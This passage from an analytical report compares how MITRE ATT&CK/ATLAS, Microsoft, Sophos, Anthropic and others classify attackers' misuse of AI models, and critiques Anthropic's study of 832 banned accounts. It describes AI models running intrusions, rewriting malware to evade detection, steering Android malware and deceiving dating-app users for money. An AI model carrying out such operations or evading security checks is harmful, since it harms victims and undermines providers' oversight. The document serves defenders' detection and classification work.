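The advice on detection is even shorter. MITRE's *Detection of Query Public AI Services* (2026) lists one method, AN2062, which consists only of a warning that much of the activity is outside the target organisation's view and a suggestion to concentrate on related stages, such as initial access. For spearphishing links, by contrast, MITRE has four methods for different systems. The *Query Public AI Services* page in D3FEND, MITRE's separate catalogue of defences, does not yet list any artifacts, meaning the files, logs and other digital objects through which a defender might notice the technique.

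MITRE is right that the target cannot see these requests. The provider can, but MITRE gives it no method for recognising them, probably because MITRE writes detection advice mainly for organisations defending their own networks. The record types that MITRE updated for these organisations in October 2026 include process creation, file access and network traffic, which a company can collect itself.

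A method for providers could have the same structure as MITRE's method for links, which has a data source, a sequence of events and a time limit. The data would be prompts and any web searches the model ran. The sequence might be a request for the names of a company's finance staff, then one for its main customers, then one for an email in a customer's name, all within a few days.

The request to write the email is the most suspicious of the three, because a salesperson might easily make the other two. But ATT&CK classifies writing the email under T1683, so a detector built for T1682 alone would have to judge users by their research. Recruiters and journalists often do similar research, so a provider would do better to look for combinations of techniques.

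### Is using a model a technique?

Analysts disagree about whether using a model is itself a technique or only a means of carrying one out. MITRE leans towards the second view. D3 Security and *MITRE has released the scheduled ATT&CK Matrix v19 update* (Positive Technologies, 2026) both report that MITRE tracks behaviour, not the tool. On this reasoning, AI makes an attacker's work faster and cheaper, but defenders still have to detect the same behaviour.

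Social Engineering (T1684), another technique new in v19, shows the advantage of this approach. Its detection strategy is to look for a suspicious contact followed by an unusual action that the user authorises, such as a password reset or a payment. This works equally well whether a person or a model wrote the message, and the recipient often cannot tell which. If ATT&CK had a separate AI version of each technique, the catalogue could almost double, and analysts would have to guess whether the attacker had used AI before choosing an identifier.

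However, MITRE has not applied the principle consistently. Unlike T1683, T1682 depends on which tool the attacker uses. Looking up a company's staff without AI falls under an older entry, Search Open Websites/Domains, while asking a chatbot for the same names falls under T1682. MITRE justifies the new entry by pointing out that AI services can combine and analyse public information "at scale", but its general principle treats greater speed and scale as a poor reason for a new technique.

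A better reason for keeping T1682 separate is that the tool changes what defenders can see. ATT&CK already makes this kind of distinction between spearphishing with a link and spearphishing with an attachment. A mail system can record a click on a link but has to inspect an attachment in some other way. Similarly, an attacker who asks a chatbot about a company, instead of browsing its website, leaves a trace with the chatbot's provider and perhaps none with the company.

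The same reasoning supports a separate entry for what LAMEHUG did. An analyst can find the commands inside ordinary malware by taking it apart. When a model writes the commands during the attack, the analyst may find only prompts, but the malware's connection to an AI service becomes a new clue. The case for separating AI-written phishing is weaker, at least for the company that receives it, because the email arrives the same way and relies on the same click. The AI provider, however, may have no evidence except the request to write the email.

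Recording the use of AI would also help researchers measure misuse. T1683 covers material made with or without AI, so nobody can count AI-written phishing campaigns from that identifier alone. Counting ordinary techniques may also give a false picture of an attacker. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) reports patterns in Anthropic's cases that cast doubt on judging how dangerous someone is by their technical skill or the number of techniques they use.

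These are good reasons to record AI use, but doing so does not require a second set of techniques. An analyst could keep ATT&CK's identifier for the behaviour and note the model's contribution in a separate field. A label that only records the use of a language model would be useless to a provider, since everyone on its platform is using one. The provider needs to know what kind of help the user wanted.

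### The nine labels in MITRE's terms

Microsoft's labels were an attempt to describe kinds of help, and MITRE's catalogues preserve only some of the detail. The closest entries in ATT&CK v19 and the July 2026 ATLAS data, judging by their definitions, are these:

| Microsoft's label | Closest entry | Match |
|---|---|---|
| LLM-informed reconnaissance | Query Public AI Services (T1682) | Close for research on targets, but not for general technical questions |
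| LLM-enhanced scripting techniques | Artificial Intelligence (T1588.007), which mentions basic scripts | Partial |
| LLM-aided development | Develop Capabilities, which covers development with or without AI | Partial |
| LLM-supported social engineering | Written Content (T1683.001) and Social Engineering (T1684), both with or without AI; in ATLAS, Spearphishing via Social Engineering LLM (AML.T0052.000) | Close |
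| LLM-assisted vulnerability research | T1588.007, which mentions vulnerability research | Partial |
| LLM-optimized payload crafting | T1588.007, which mentions developing and refining payloads | Partial |
| LLM-enhanced anomaly detection evasion | T1588.007, which mentions disguising malicious code | Partial |
| LLM-directed security feature bypass | Only general entries on defeating security controls | No equivalent |
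| LLM-advised resource development | Only the general tactic of resource development | No equivalent |

Microsoft had no real example of either of the two labels that lack a MITRE equivalent, so MITRE had little reason to add them. The AI-enabled techniques in v20 may have filled some of the remaining gaps.

Microsoft used two labels that it left out of its appendix. One, "LLM-refined operational command techniques", is now a reasonable match for Generate Malicious Commands in ATLAS, at least for Charcoal Typhoon, which wanted advanced commands to use after a break-in. The other, for technical translation and explanation, still has no obvious match. When Salmon Typhoon translated technical papers, it was neither researching a particular target, as T1682 requires, nor clearly producing material for an operation, as T1683 requires.

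Four of the nine labels now lead to T1588.007. Merging them removes some of the overlaps that made Microsoft's list hard to apply, but it also removes the distinctions between them. In Microsoft's list, an analyst had three plausible labels for the user whose scanning script kept crashing. In ATT&CK, the analyst might choose T1588.007, because the user got help from a model, or Develop Capabilities, because the user was building a tool. Choosing T1588.007 would put this user in the same category as someone who asked for ransomware.

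### When the catalogue changes

A provider that has mapped its cases to ATT&CK may have to redo part of that mapping when MITRE revises the catalogue. The largest change in v19 was to Defense Evasion, the tactic for avoiding detection. MITRE split it into Stealth, in which attackers hide among normal activity, and Defense Impairment, in which they disable or damage security controls.

The division helps defenders decide how to respond. D3 Security recommends further investigation when an attacker may be hiding, but immediate containment when someone has tampered with a security control. The new numbering can mislead anyone comparing records over time, because Stealth now has Defense Evasion's old identifier, TA0005, while Defense Impairment has a new one, TA0112. An old search for TA0005 still works, but it now finds a smaller set of behaviours.

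Suppose a provider recorded 40 accounts under TA0005 in 2025, 30 whose users wanted to hide malicious code and 10 whose users wanted to switch off antivirus software. In 2026 it finds 40 accounts with the same requests, but a search for TA0005 now returns only 30, an apparent fall of a quarter. D3 Security made this point when it told customers that "No adversary changed their behavior on April 28." Adding the 10 accounts under TA0112 restores the total only if no account belongs under both tactics. MITRE lists some techniques under both, and if 5 of the 30 accounts involved one of those, the two searches would return 45 results for 40 accounts.

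MITRE published a file for converting old entries to new ones, which works best for entries that MITRE merged. For example, T1562 (Impair Defenses) and two of its sub-techniques became T1685 (Disable or Modify Tools). An analyst can automatically update records that use any of these three older entries, but cannot tell from a new T1685 record which of the three it would have used.

Entries that MITRE split are harder to update. T1211 used to cover exploiting a software flaw to evade defences in general. It now covers only exploits used to hide, and a new entry, T1687, covers exploits used to break a defence. D3 Security advises readers to go through their detection rules one at a time and choose the entry that fits the attacker's goal. A provider would have to reclassify its old cases the same way, which it could not do if it had kept the identifiers but deleted the conversations.

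Microsoft defined "LLM-enhanced anomaly detection evasion" as blending in with normal behaviour or traffic, which MITRE now classes as Stealth. But the only group that received the label, Crimson Sandstorm, had asked how to disable antivirus software, which MITRE now classes as Defense Impairment. Someone who converted the label to a MITRE tactic without checking the original request would choose the wrong one.

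ATLAS adds to the confusion because its July 2026 data still has a Defense Evasion tactic, which MITRE links to TA0005, the identifier for Stealth in ATT&CK. Organizations can't always stay with an older version of ATT&CK either. According to Elastic's *Remap detection rules to MITRE ATT&CK v19*, users of the company's security software can no longer assign their own detection rules to tactics or techniques from v18 or earlier.

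New entries can also distort comparisons. T1682 did not exist in 2025, so records from that year would contain no examples of it, however many people had asked a model about their targets. A provider that started using the identifier in 2026 would see a sudden increase. The number of techniques available also affects counts of how many an attacker uses. MITRE listed 216 techniques for company networks in October 2025 and 227 a year later. To compare the two years fairly, a provider would have to classify the original requests from both with the same version of ATT&CK.

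## Classifying misuse by stage, by the model's role and by harm

Microsoft's nine labels and most entries in MITRE's catalogues sort misuse by what the attacker does. Security and AI companies have also sorted it by the stage an attack has reached, how much of the work the model does, and the resulting harm. A stage usually applies to a request or a run of similar requests, while a harm area applies to a whole operation, so one account can pass through six stages within one harm area.

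### By stage of the attack

In March 2026 Microsoft organised a new account of AI misuse around the stages of an intrusion, from reconnaissance to extortion. It covers what happens after a break-in in much more detail than the 2024 list. Attackers ask models to explain unfamiliar security software, work out why an attempt to gain higher privileges failed, pick out the data most worth stealing and decide how much ransom to demand. None of the nine labels clearly covered such requests, which is presumably why OpenAI added one for post-compromise activity.

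Stages are useful to a company under attack, which needs to know how far the intruder has got. They are harder for a provider to use because a stage, like a tactic in ATT&CK, depends on what the user plans to do with the answer. Microsoft's main example is Jasper Sleet, its name for North Koreans who get remote IT jobs under false identities. Microsoft classifies their requests for email address formats and lists of names (such as 100 Greek names) as reconnaissance, because they are researching a persona. It also mentions names and email formats under social engineering, where attackers are creating a persona, so the same prompt could belong to either stage.

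Microsoft also says it will distinguish AI used as an accelerator from AI used as a weapon, but it never defines the two or says which of its examples belong to each. "Accelerator" seems to mean help with work that people still direct, since Microsoft uses the word for malware development in which humans choose the goals and decide what to deploy. A "weapon" might be malware that calls a model while it runs, or an agent that carries out an attack. The use of AI by Coral Sleet, another North Korean group, is hard to classify. The group used agentic tools to create fake company websites, set up servers and test malware, so AI did a long series of tasks, but all of them were preparation.

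The stage of an attack also doesn't show how much the model did. Lateral movement, for example, is moving from one compromised computer to others on the same network. Microsoft found attackers who used AI to plan these moves and fix problems but carried out the moves themselves. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Russian espionage group, GTG-20006, that had Claude run commands on victims' systems and move through their networks under the group's direction. Both cases are classified as lateral movement, although the second should worry a provider more.

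### By the model's role

Published cases suggest four main roles for a model: adviser, producer of content or code, component of running malware, and operator. Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), a regular report from the Google Threat Intelligence Group, has examples of all four in its May edition. Sophos' *A double-edged bleeding edge*, from a British security company, uses three categories instead:

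- **AI-generated:** the model produces something, such as code or a phishing message, and a person uses it.
- **AI-augmented:** the model and the attacker share the work, often while the attack is running.
- **AI-orchestrated:** a person sets the goal and the model carries out the steps.

MITRE's OCCULT, a method for testing models' hacking abilities, also has three roles: knowledge assistant, co-orchestrator and autonomous operator. OCCULT classifies what a model does in a test, so its results can show that the model is capable of a role but not that any attacker has used the model that way.

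| Role | Example from Google | Closest Sophos category | Closest OCCULT role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser | Working out who does what in a large company's finance and security departments | AI-augmented | Knowledge assistant |
| Producer | Writing useless code to disguise CANFAIL, malware aimed at Ukrainian organisations | AI-generated | Knowledge assistant, loosely |
| Component | Telling PROMPTSPY, a piece of Android malware, where to tap on an infected phone | AI-augmented | No clear match |
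| Operator | Running the agent tools Hexstrike and Strix against a Japanese technology firm | AI-orchestrated | Co-orchestrator or autonomous operator |

The table shows a problem with the order of Sophos's categories, which it calls a "gradient of autonomy". An attacker who asks a model about a company's staff is in the middle category, while one who has a model write an entire malicious program is in the lowest. The categories also overlap. Sophos mentions exploits under AI-generated code and exploit development under AI-augmented support. It puts a campaign against Mexican government organisations under both AI-generated and AI-orchestrated, because the attacker used models to write tools and to carry out parts of the intrusion. That incident needs at least two labels, although Sophos wants a "fast, unambiguous label" for each incident.

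The PROMPTSPY malware shows that it can be hard to tell whether a model is acting as a component or an operator. The malware turns the contents of the phone's screen into text and sends it to one of Google's Gemini models, along with a goal. The model replies with an action and screen coordinates, and the malware performs the tap or swipe. One goal was to pin the malware in the phone's list of recent apps, which helps it stay active. Google thinks the attackers could set other goals, because the goal is separate from the fixed part of the prompt.

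PROMPTSPY is AI-augmented by Sophos's definitions because it is malware that calls a commercial model for instructions. Google discusses it under the heading "AI-Augmented Attack Orchestration", which combines two of Sophos's levels. The disagreement is understandable because the model chooses each action without human supervision, but only within a program that a person wrote and installed.

These roles are mainly useful to a provider because they suggest where to look for misuse. Misuse of a model as an adviser appears in conversations, and misuse of it as an operator appears in tool calls. When the model is a component of malware such as PROMPTSPY, the provider receives automated requests from victims' phones, made with the attackers' access keys. PROMPTSPY prompts the model to adopt a harmless persona and calculate positions on a screen, which could easily pass for software testing. The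 attackers can also replace the keys remotely, so blocking one key may not stop the malware for long.

The model's role sometimes matters to victims too. Sophos points out that existing defences still work against AI-generated malware because they examine the finished file. They work less well against malware such as LAMEHUG, which gets its commands from a model during the attack. Sophos also describes malware that carries its own small model. Defenders would have no connection to an AI service to detect, and no provider would see the prompts, but Sophos knew of no real example.

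#### How common each role is

Google's reports have given more attention to the operator role over time. Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (November 2025) reported that attackers were no longer using AI only for productivity gains and were deploying malware that changes its behaviour as it runs. The February 2026 edition still emphasised productivity, but the May edition described the model as "no longer merely a passive advisor". Ofonagoro's *Google Warns Hackers Are Turning AI Agents Into Attack Tools* (2026) summarised the September edition as a warning about agents that automate stages of an attack and collect login credentials with less human direction. The title of Google's November edition states that agentic activity "Crosses a Significant Threshold".

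These reports are better evidence of new uses than of common ones. In March, Microsoft had not yet seen attackers use agents on a large scale. Even in May, Google found that attackers mostly used models as ordinary people do, for research and for fixing problems. Anthropic reported in September that AI directly carried out or orchestrated most of the cyber operations it described, but it had chosen its most notable and novel cases. Nobody can combine these findings into a reliable estimate of each role's share of misuse.

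### Using AI and attacking it

Sophos separates malicious use of AI from malicious targeting of AI before it considers roles. Google divides its May report in much the same way, while MITRE's catalogues blur the distinction.

Sophos's distinction between targeting AI and using it maliciously is unclear in some cases. Sophos counts fake installers for popular AI tools as targeting, although the victims are people searching for software and the attacker doesn't have to attack any AI system. It counts hijacking a company's AI workflow as malicious use, although the workflow is plainly a target.

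Distillation, which means training one model on another's answers, causes the most trouble for providers. Some companies do it without permission by sending huge numbers of requests through fraudulent accounts. Anthropic attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to Alibaba, the Chinese technology company. Sophos classes this copying as "targeting", an attack on the model, but the people responsible are also the provider's users, and the provider can ban their accounts. A provider that left targeting out of its taxonomy would omit one of its largest misuse problems.

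### By kind of harm

Anthropic sorts the operations in its September report into seven harm areas: hacking, influence operations, surveillance, fraud, dangerous biological research, work on conventional weapons, and distillation. One area can group requests that look harmless separately. For example, a procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau asked Claude for supplier searches, tender documents and requests for quotes, each of which Anthropic found mundane. But the same user also had Claude write briefings that described the purchases as a way to get around European trade controls, and the buyers apparently included Russian defence customers. Anthropic put the case under weapons.

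Some operations belong in more than one area. The surveillance section includes a company that used Claude to profile social media users in Iran and the Persian Gulf, but the company was also building a stock of more than 255 fake accounts. In another case, which Anthropic linked to an Iranian opposition movement, the operators compiled profiles of people inside Iran, including their arrest histories. That case is in the influence section, so someone who searched only the surveillance cases would miss it.

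A harm area describes the kind of harm but not the amount. Anthropic tries to assess the model's contribution through "uplift", meaning how much more harm an attacker caused with AI than without it, in terms of speed, scale and depth. GTG-20006 is a clear example of speed. When a security product detected the group's malware, AI agents rewrote the malware until the product no longer detected it. In an example of scale, a suspected affiliate of the criminal group ShinyHunters took more than 2,100 sets of access tokens, covering over 40 organisations, in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work.

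Uplift is hard to judge because it depends on what the attacker would have done without the model, which no one can observe. Another suspected ShinyHunters affiliate downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched them for passwords and keys that developers had left in the code. The search used TruffleHog, an existing scanning tool, on ten rented servers. Ordinary automation could explain much of that scale, so the number of apps is poor evidence of what Claude added.

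Heavy use is not good evidence of uplift. One researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks about work on bird flu that Anthropic considered dangerous. Anthropic judged the help to be mainly clerical, because its safeguards had confined the work to its weakest models. A larger role for the model also doesn't always mean more harm, since people directed every step in several of the most serious break-ins in Anthropic's report.

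### Propaganda and fraud

MITRE designed ATT&CK for attacks on computer networks, and many of its tactics, such as gaining initial access or higher privileges, have no equivalent in propaganda. Analysts who use network categories for propaganda anyway can lose a lot of detail. For example, Google's May report describes Operation Overload, a pro-Russian campaign that took real news videos, added misleading footage and apparently cloned the journalists' voices. The report's ATLAS table lists this only as "Generate Deepfakes", which covers just how the operators probably made the audio. Google explains in a note beside the label that the operators were impersonating people and exploiting the media's legitimacy, but a search or count by label would miss that.

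Fraud is also hard to classify by stages of intrusion, because there may be no intrusion. The victim of a romance scam, for example, may install nothing and send the money willingly.

OpenAI organises its cases of covert influence operations differently. *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) defines these operations as deceptive attempts to manipulate public opinion or political outcomes by people who hide their identity or intentions. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published in October 2026, describes the actor in each case, then what the actor did, then the impact. The activity headings vary by case. The case on Dark Clark, a Russian operation, has the heading "Creating fakes", while the case on an Iranian operation has "Planting articles" and "Mass commenting". These headings are easy to understand, but they are not a fixed list that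 another provider could apply.

#### Rating the impact

The impact rating is more standardised, since OpenAI and Anthropic both use the Breakout Scale, a six-category measure from the Brookings Institution. According to Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops*, a Category 1 campaign stayed within one community or platform. A Category 2 campaign reached several communities on one platform, or one community on several platforms. A Category 6 campaign led to a policy response or some other concrete action, such as violence.

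The scale measures the reach of a whole operation, which can have little to do with how the operation used AI, so a rating should not be treated as a measure of uplift. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) reports that Dark Clark was the first operation OpenAI had disrupted at Category 5. Yet its operators mainly used ChatGPT to write reports for an unknown superior, and in most cases OpenAI did not see them use its models to create campaign material. They had set up a fake research centre, and Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026) reports that much of its published work was apparently original research by local employees who did not know they were working for Russians. ChatGPT did help with some forged leaks.

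In one of Anthropic's cases, a French advertising agency used Claude to fill about 70 fake news sites with at least 8,913 articles in around 20 languages. Anthropic found little sign of real readers and rated the operation Category 2. In another case, a Russian-speaking user in the Central African Republic used a single account to write propaganda for a real radio station, which broadcast it daily. That operation was Category 4. The radio station explains the difference in category more than the volume of AI text does. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) reports a similar pattern in OpenAI's October cases, where stories placed in established media seemed to reach more people than fake social media accounts did.

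Ratings also depend on what investigators can find after the material leaves the provider's platform. Anthropic gave Category 3 to an operation that it linked to officials in the United Arab Emirates. The operation had written testimony for two people to deliver at the UN Human Rights Council, but Anthropic could not confirm that any of it had reached its audience. If it had confirmed this, a higher rating might have been justified, even though the user's requests to Claude would have been the same.

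#### DISARM

DISARM, an open catalogue of influence techniques modelled on ATT&CK, fills part of the gap because it describes conduct, which the Breakout Scale does not. It covers the planning, preparation, execution and assessment of a campaign, and includes techniques such as creating personas and setting up fake news sites. An analyst could use it to record the French agency's sites, invented journalists and commenting accounts as separate behaviours, then look for the same combination in another company's cases.

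However, DISARM has much the same weakness for a provider as ATT&CK. It describes a campaign, but the provider may see only requests to rewrite news articles. The agency had Claude rewrite the same stories with opposite political slants for different audiences, a pattern that is suspicious across many requests but much less so in a single one. DISARM is also a poor fit for fraud, since its techniques are for influencing audiences, not taking their money.

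### One fraud under every scheme

Anthropic's case GTG-15001 is a useful test of these taxonomies because it involved no break-in and no political message. A Chinese app studio used Claude to build more than 20 dating apps and to run the AI personas that chatted with their users, while advertising the service as fully human. In two weeks of April 2026, more than 4,700 personas talked to at least 25,000 people and sent about 2.36 million messages, an average of at most about 94 per person. Users who ran out of messages had to buy more.

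About a quarter of the profiles belonged to real people, whom the studio paid to make video calls and follow users on social media. This helped convince users that the other profiles were genuine too.

| Scheme | What it classifies | Label for the dating apps | What the label leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's nine labels | A kind of request | LLM-aided development; LLM-supported social engineering | That Claude held the conversations itself |
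| ATT&CK v19 | An attacker's technique | Written Content; Social Engineering | The model's part and the number of conversations |
| Microsoft's stages | A use of AI at one point in an attack | Resource development; social engineering | How the studio made money |
| Four roles | The model's part in an operation | Producer of code; operator of personas | The deception and the victims |
| OCCULT | A model's role in a test | Autonomous operator, by analogy | Whether anyone misused the model |
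| Sophos | An incident | Malicious use; AI-generated code and AI-orchestrated conversations | The kind of harm |
| Anthropic's harm areas | An operation | Scams and fraud | The method |
| Anthropic's uplift | An operation, compared with the same one without AI | High for scale | How many people the studio could have deceived anyway |
| Breakout Scale | The reach of an influence operation | Does not apply | The whole case |
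| DISARM | Conduct in an influence campaign | Fake personas | The payments |

The roles and the harm area are the most informative pair of labels. Together they show that a model was deceiving people for money with little human involvement, which no single label in the table shows. Sophos's top category for autonomy fits the conversations, but neither of its two subcategories does, because one covers network intrusions and the other covers hijacked AI workflows.

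Most of these labels could have been assigned only after an investigation. The instructions to Claude looked like those of an ordinary roleplay or companion app, and Anthropic found that neither the deception nor the payments were visible in any single exchange. A reviewer who classified requests one at a time would probably not have labelled any of them as misuse. Clearer evidence came from other sources, such as developer documents describing a feature that switched on only during app store review.

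The correct role also depended on which provider was classifying the case. The studio used another company's model to suggest three replies to its paid workers, who tapped one to send it. That provider would have seen a producer of short messages that a person approved, while Anthropic saw an operator running thousands of conversations. If each company had reported the case separately, a reader comparing their labels could easily have counted one fraud as two.

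## What 832 banned accounts show

In June 2026, Guru and colleagues at Anthropic published a study that matched a year's worth of banned accounts to ATT&CK and gave each account a risk score. The project, called the LLM ATT&CK Navigator, counts how common each kind of misuse is, which threat reports built on notable cases can't do. Its results are the best available numbers on how hackers use a commercial model, but several of the conclusions have less support than they appear to.

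### From banned account to technique

Of the accounts that Anthropic banned between March 2025 and March 2026 for breaking its rules on hacking, 832 had enough detail to map. Anthropic found these accounts through automated safeguards and investigations by its threat intelligence team.

For each account, the team wrote a summary of what the user had done, picked out the tactics, techniques and procedures in it, and matched them to entries in ATT&CK v18. For example, if a user wanted a program to copy passwords saved in a browser and then wanted to disguise it from antivirus software, the account would get one entry each for malware development, stealing credentials from browsers, and obfuscation.

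This produced 13,873 observations, covering all 14 tactics in v18 and 482 different entries. The 482 must include sub-techniques, since ATT&CK had only 216 full techniques for company networks at the time. About 1% of the observations matched entries in MITRE's separate list for mobile devices.

The total averages 16.7 observations per account, and the median account had 16 distinct techniques. Guru and colleagues therefore probably counted each technique once per account, however often the user repeated it. If so, the data doesn't distinguish someone who asked for one piece of malware from someone who asked for fifty.

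The labels also don't show whether Claude wrote code for a technique or carried it out as an agent. An account could be labelled with a technique in either case, according to Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026), which analyses an earlier version of the same data.

### What the users wanted

| ATT&CK entry | What it covers | Share of accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Evasion (a whole tactic, since split in v19) | Avoiding or disabling security measures | 84.4% |
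| Malware Development | Writing malicious programs | 67.3% (560 accounts) |
| Obfuscated Files or Information | Disguising code or data | 64.7% |
| Data from Local System | Collecting files from a computer | 55.9% |
| Impair Defenses | Disabling or tampering with security tools | 54.9% |
| Process Injection | Running malicious code inside a legitimate program | 30.3% |
| Lateral Movement (a whole tactic) | Spreading from one computer to others in a network | 6.5% (54 accounts) |

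Most of this activity was preparation. Lateral movement, privilege escalation, exfiltration (taking data out of a network) and impact (damage such as encrypting files for ransom) made up only 8.7% of the observations. Fewer than 12 accounts used Claude with remote services, such as the SSH protocol for controlling another computer. Attacks on cloud infrastructure and on Active Directory, which many companies use to manage employees' accounts, were also less common than Guru and colleagues would expect from ordinary intrusions.

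They conclude that attackers mostly use models before they get into a network. That is plausible, but some of the difference may come from the summaries. Suppose a user asks for a script that copies itself to every computer it can reach. An analyst who knows what the script is for can record lateral movement, while one who sees only a request to fix a file-copying function may record malware development, or nothing.

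### The ARiES score

Anthropic's risk score, the AI Risk Enablement Score (ARiES), runs from 0 to 100 and has three components:

| Component | Points | What earns points |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | 0–35 | Clear malicious intent, technical skill, matches with threat intelligence, attempts to avoid detection |
| Vulnerability | 0–35 | The model's ability to help with the requested harm, and the interface used, with the API and coding agents scoring highest |
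| Impact | 0–30 | Scores from Anthropic's safety classifiers, and investigators' view of the actual or potential consequences |

Security analysts traditionally multiply threat, vulnerability and impact, reasoning that an attack fails if any of them is missing. Anthropic adds them instead, because Guru and colleagues wanted to know which users deserve attention and didn't want to overlook a user when one component was zero or unclear.

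Two invented accounts show what this changes. One belongs to a skilled malware writer with no known victims, and the other to a clumsy intruder who has broken into a few small companies. Because the components have different maximums, I divide each by its maximum before multiplying them (28 out of 35 becomes 0.8). The table shows the product as a score out of 100.

| Account | Threat | Vulnerability | Impact | Added | Multiplied |
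|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malware writer | 28 | 28 | 0 | 56 | 0 |
| Clumsy intruder | 14 | 14 | 12 | 40 | 6.4 |

Addition ranks the malware writer above the intruder, and multiplication reverses the order. If investigators then find one victim of the malware and raise its impact to 6, the added score rises only from 56 to 62, but the multiplied score jumps from 0 to 12.8 and overtakes the intruder's. Addition ranks the malware writer high before a victim is found, which is more useful to a provider that wants to stop the malware before anyone uses it.

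The drawback is that a user can score highly without meaning any harm. One of Anthropic's scenarios is a novice who experiments with a coding agent and accidentally produces an exploit that can spread by itself. Even with no points for threat, this user could score up to 65, while the banned accounts averaged 46.8. The score can therefore help investigators decide whom to look at, but it would be a bad basis for automatic bans. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that it also doesn't predict whether an attack will succeed.

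Outsiders can't recalculate the scores, because the study doesn't give the points for each signal or the boundaries between the low, medium, high and critical tiers. Some of the scoring also takes judgement. Impact includes potential consequences, so one investigator might give the malware writer zero points and another might give 10 for what the malware could do. Claude grades the user's technical skill from the prompts and the use of tools.

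### What goes with a high score

Lateral movement was the strongest marker of risk. The 54 accounts that used Claude for it scored 56.4 on average, which was 10.5 points higher than the other accounts. Several other techniques used inside a victim's network were three to five times as common among the highest-risk actors as in the whole sample. They included extracting passwords from an operating system and installing web shells, which are hidden programs for controlling a web server. Remote services were also on this list, but they involved fewer than 12 accounts, so a handful of people could have produced that result.

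The number of techniques an account used was only weakly correlated with its risk score. The correlation was 0.27, which means it accounts for about 7% of the variation in scores. For example, the espionage group GTG-1002 received the maximum score of 100 with 30 techniques, while several low-risk accounts used more.

Technical skill did little better at predicting the score. Because skill is part of the score, Guru and colleagues removed it first, and found a correlation of 0.28 between skill and the rest of the score. Removing it barely changed the ranking of the 832 accounts and left the top six in the same order. Skill wasn't closely tied to the number of techniques either. According to Anthropic's shorter summary of the study, the least skilled users averaged about 16 techniques and the most skilled about 20.

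Actors' risk profiles also seemed not to depend on which interface they used. Those who used only the chatbot, only the API or only coding tools had statistically indistinguishable profiles. About 80% of the actors misused Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

These findings would help a provider decide which accounts to investigate first, but the one about lateral movement may be partly circular. A user moving through a real company's network is already causing harm, which earns points for impact. Guru and colleagues also write that lateral movement, password extraction and web shells carry the highest "per-actor risk weight in our scoring". If that means these techniques add points, accounts with them would score higher whatever else their users did. Guru and colleagues removed skill from the score before testing skill, but they report no similar test for lateral movement.

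The interface result has the opposite problem, because the scoring gives more points for using the API or coding agents. If chatbot users still reached similar totals, either the interface is worth very few points or chatbot users scored higher on something else. Removing the interface points might show that chatbot users were slightly more dangerous.

The weak correlations also come from a narrow group of users, all of whom had done enough to get banned and had left a detailed record. Height is a poor guide to who scores most among professional basketball players because nearly all of them are tall, but it would be a better guide in a random crowd. Similarly, a provider might learn much more about a user from the number of attack techniques when it is looking at all its customers.

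### The rise from 33.5% to 56.1%

The share of accounts with a medium risk score or higher rose from 33.5% in the first six months to 56.1% in the second. Anthropic's summary presents this as evidence that AI is making attackers more dangerous, but according to the full study, better detection may have contributed to the rise.

Nearly all of the rise was from low to medium. Verizon analysed a version of the data that had 793 actors and ended a month earlier, and less than 1% of them, at most seven, were in the high or critical tier. Most of the 54 accounts with lateral movement, the strongest marker of risk, were therefore almost certainly rated medium or low.

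A modest change in scores can move many accounts across a boundary. If the scores followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points, an average increase of just under 6 points would raise the share above the boundary from 33.5% to 56.1%. The study does not give the real spread or the average for each half, so the true increase could be smaller or larger.

Users' requests changed much less than the scores did. The median number of techniques was 16 in both halves, and the most common techniques stayed about the same. Account discovery, in which an intruder looks for user accounts on a compromised system, rose by 8.9%, and automated exfiltration rose by 6.2%. Capability development fell by 12% and phishing by 8.6%. Guru and colleagues call this a "subtle directional shift" but don't specify whether the figures are percentages or percentage points. In its summary, Anthropic uses two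 of these figures to argue that attackers are applying AI deeper into their attacks.

If behaviour was fairly stable, some of the rise probably came from other parts of the score. Verizon lists the number of detection hits among the signals Anthropic uses to rate risk. An account that set off two detectors in April 2025 might have set off four in January 2026, after Anthropic had added more, and so scored higher for the same conduct. Better detection could also have changed which accounts Anthropic caught, or how much it learned about each.

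Anthropic could test this by running its newest detectors on the old accounts and scoring them again. If the figure for the first half were still about a third, the case that attackers really changed would be much stronger.

The study also states that the number of people using AI for hacking is growing. That may be true, but the sample can't show it, because Guru and colleagues do not report how many of the 832 accounts came from each half of the year. Even a larger number in the second half could simply reflect more customers, more investigators or more detailed records.

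### Who is missing

Choosing accounts with detailed records probably favoured some kinds of misuse over others. A coding agent leaves files, commands and error messages that an analyst can map to techniques, while someone who asks a chatbot to translate three phishing emails leaves very little. This may be one reason Claude Code and malware are so prominent in the results, and it makes 67.3% a poor estimate of the share of all malicious users who write malware.

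An attacker who spreads work over many accounts could be missing from the sample. The ScopeCreep operator, who used each ChatGPT account for a single conversation, would have left little to map in any one account. If such an attacker did leave enough detail, each account might be counted separately. Guru and colleagues use "accounts" and "actors" interchangeably and don't say whether they checked for people with more than one account.

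The sample has no legitimate users either. Software companies obfuscate their code to make it harder to copy, and security testers inject code into running programs to check whether a client's defences detect it. As with Microsoft's five groups, a provider can't judge how suspicious such requests are without knowing how often ordinary customers make them. The lateral movement result compares attackers only with other attackers. It can help a provider rank accounts it already suspects, but it doesn't show how often a search for new attackers would flag legitimate users.

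Anthropic also detected, banned, summarised, labelled and scored the accounts itself. Any legitimate security researcher it banned by mistake would appear in the data as an attacker. If its safeguards were better at detecting malware than fraud or reconnaissance, malware would look more common than it is.

Anthropic has since expanded its automated detectors to look for techniques associated with high risk scores. This is a sensible use of the results, and one way a catalogue of behaviour can inform detection. But it will make the next such study harder to interpret, because Anthropic will catch more high-risk accounts even if attackers don't change their behaviour. The study gives no figures on how well the new detectors work.

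### How well people agree on the labels

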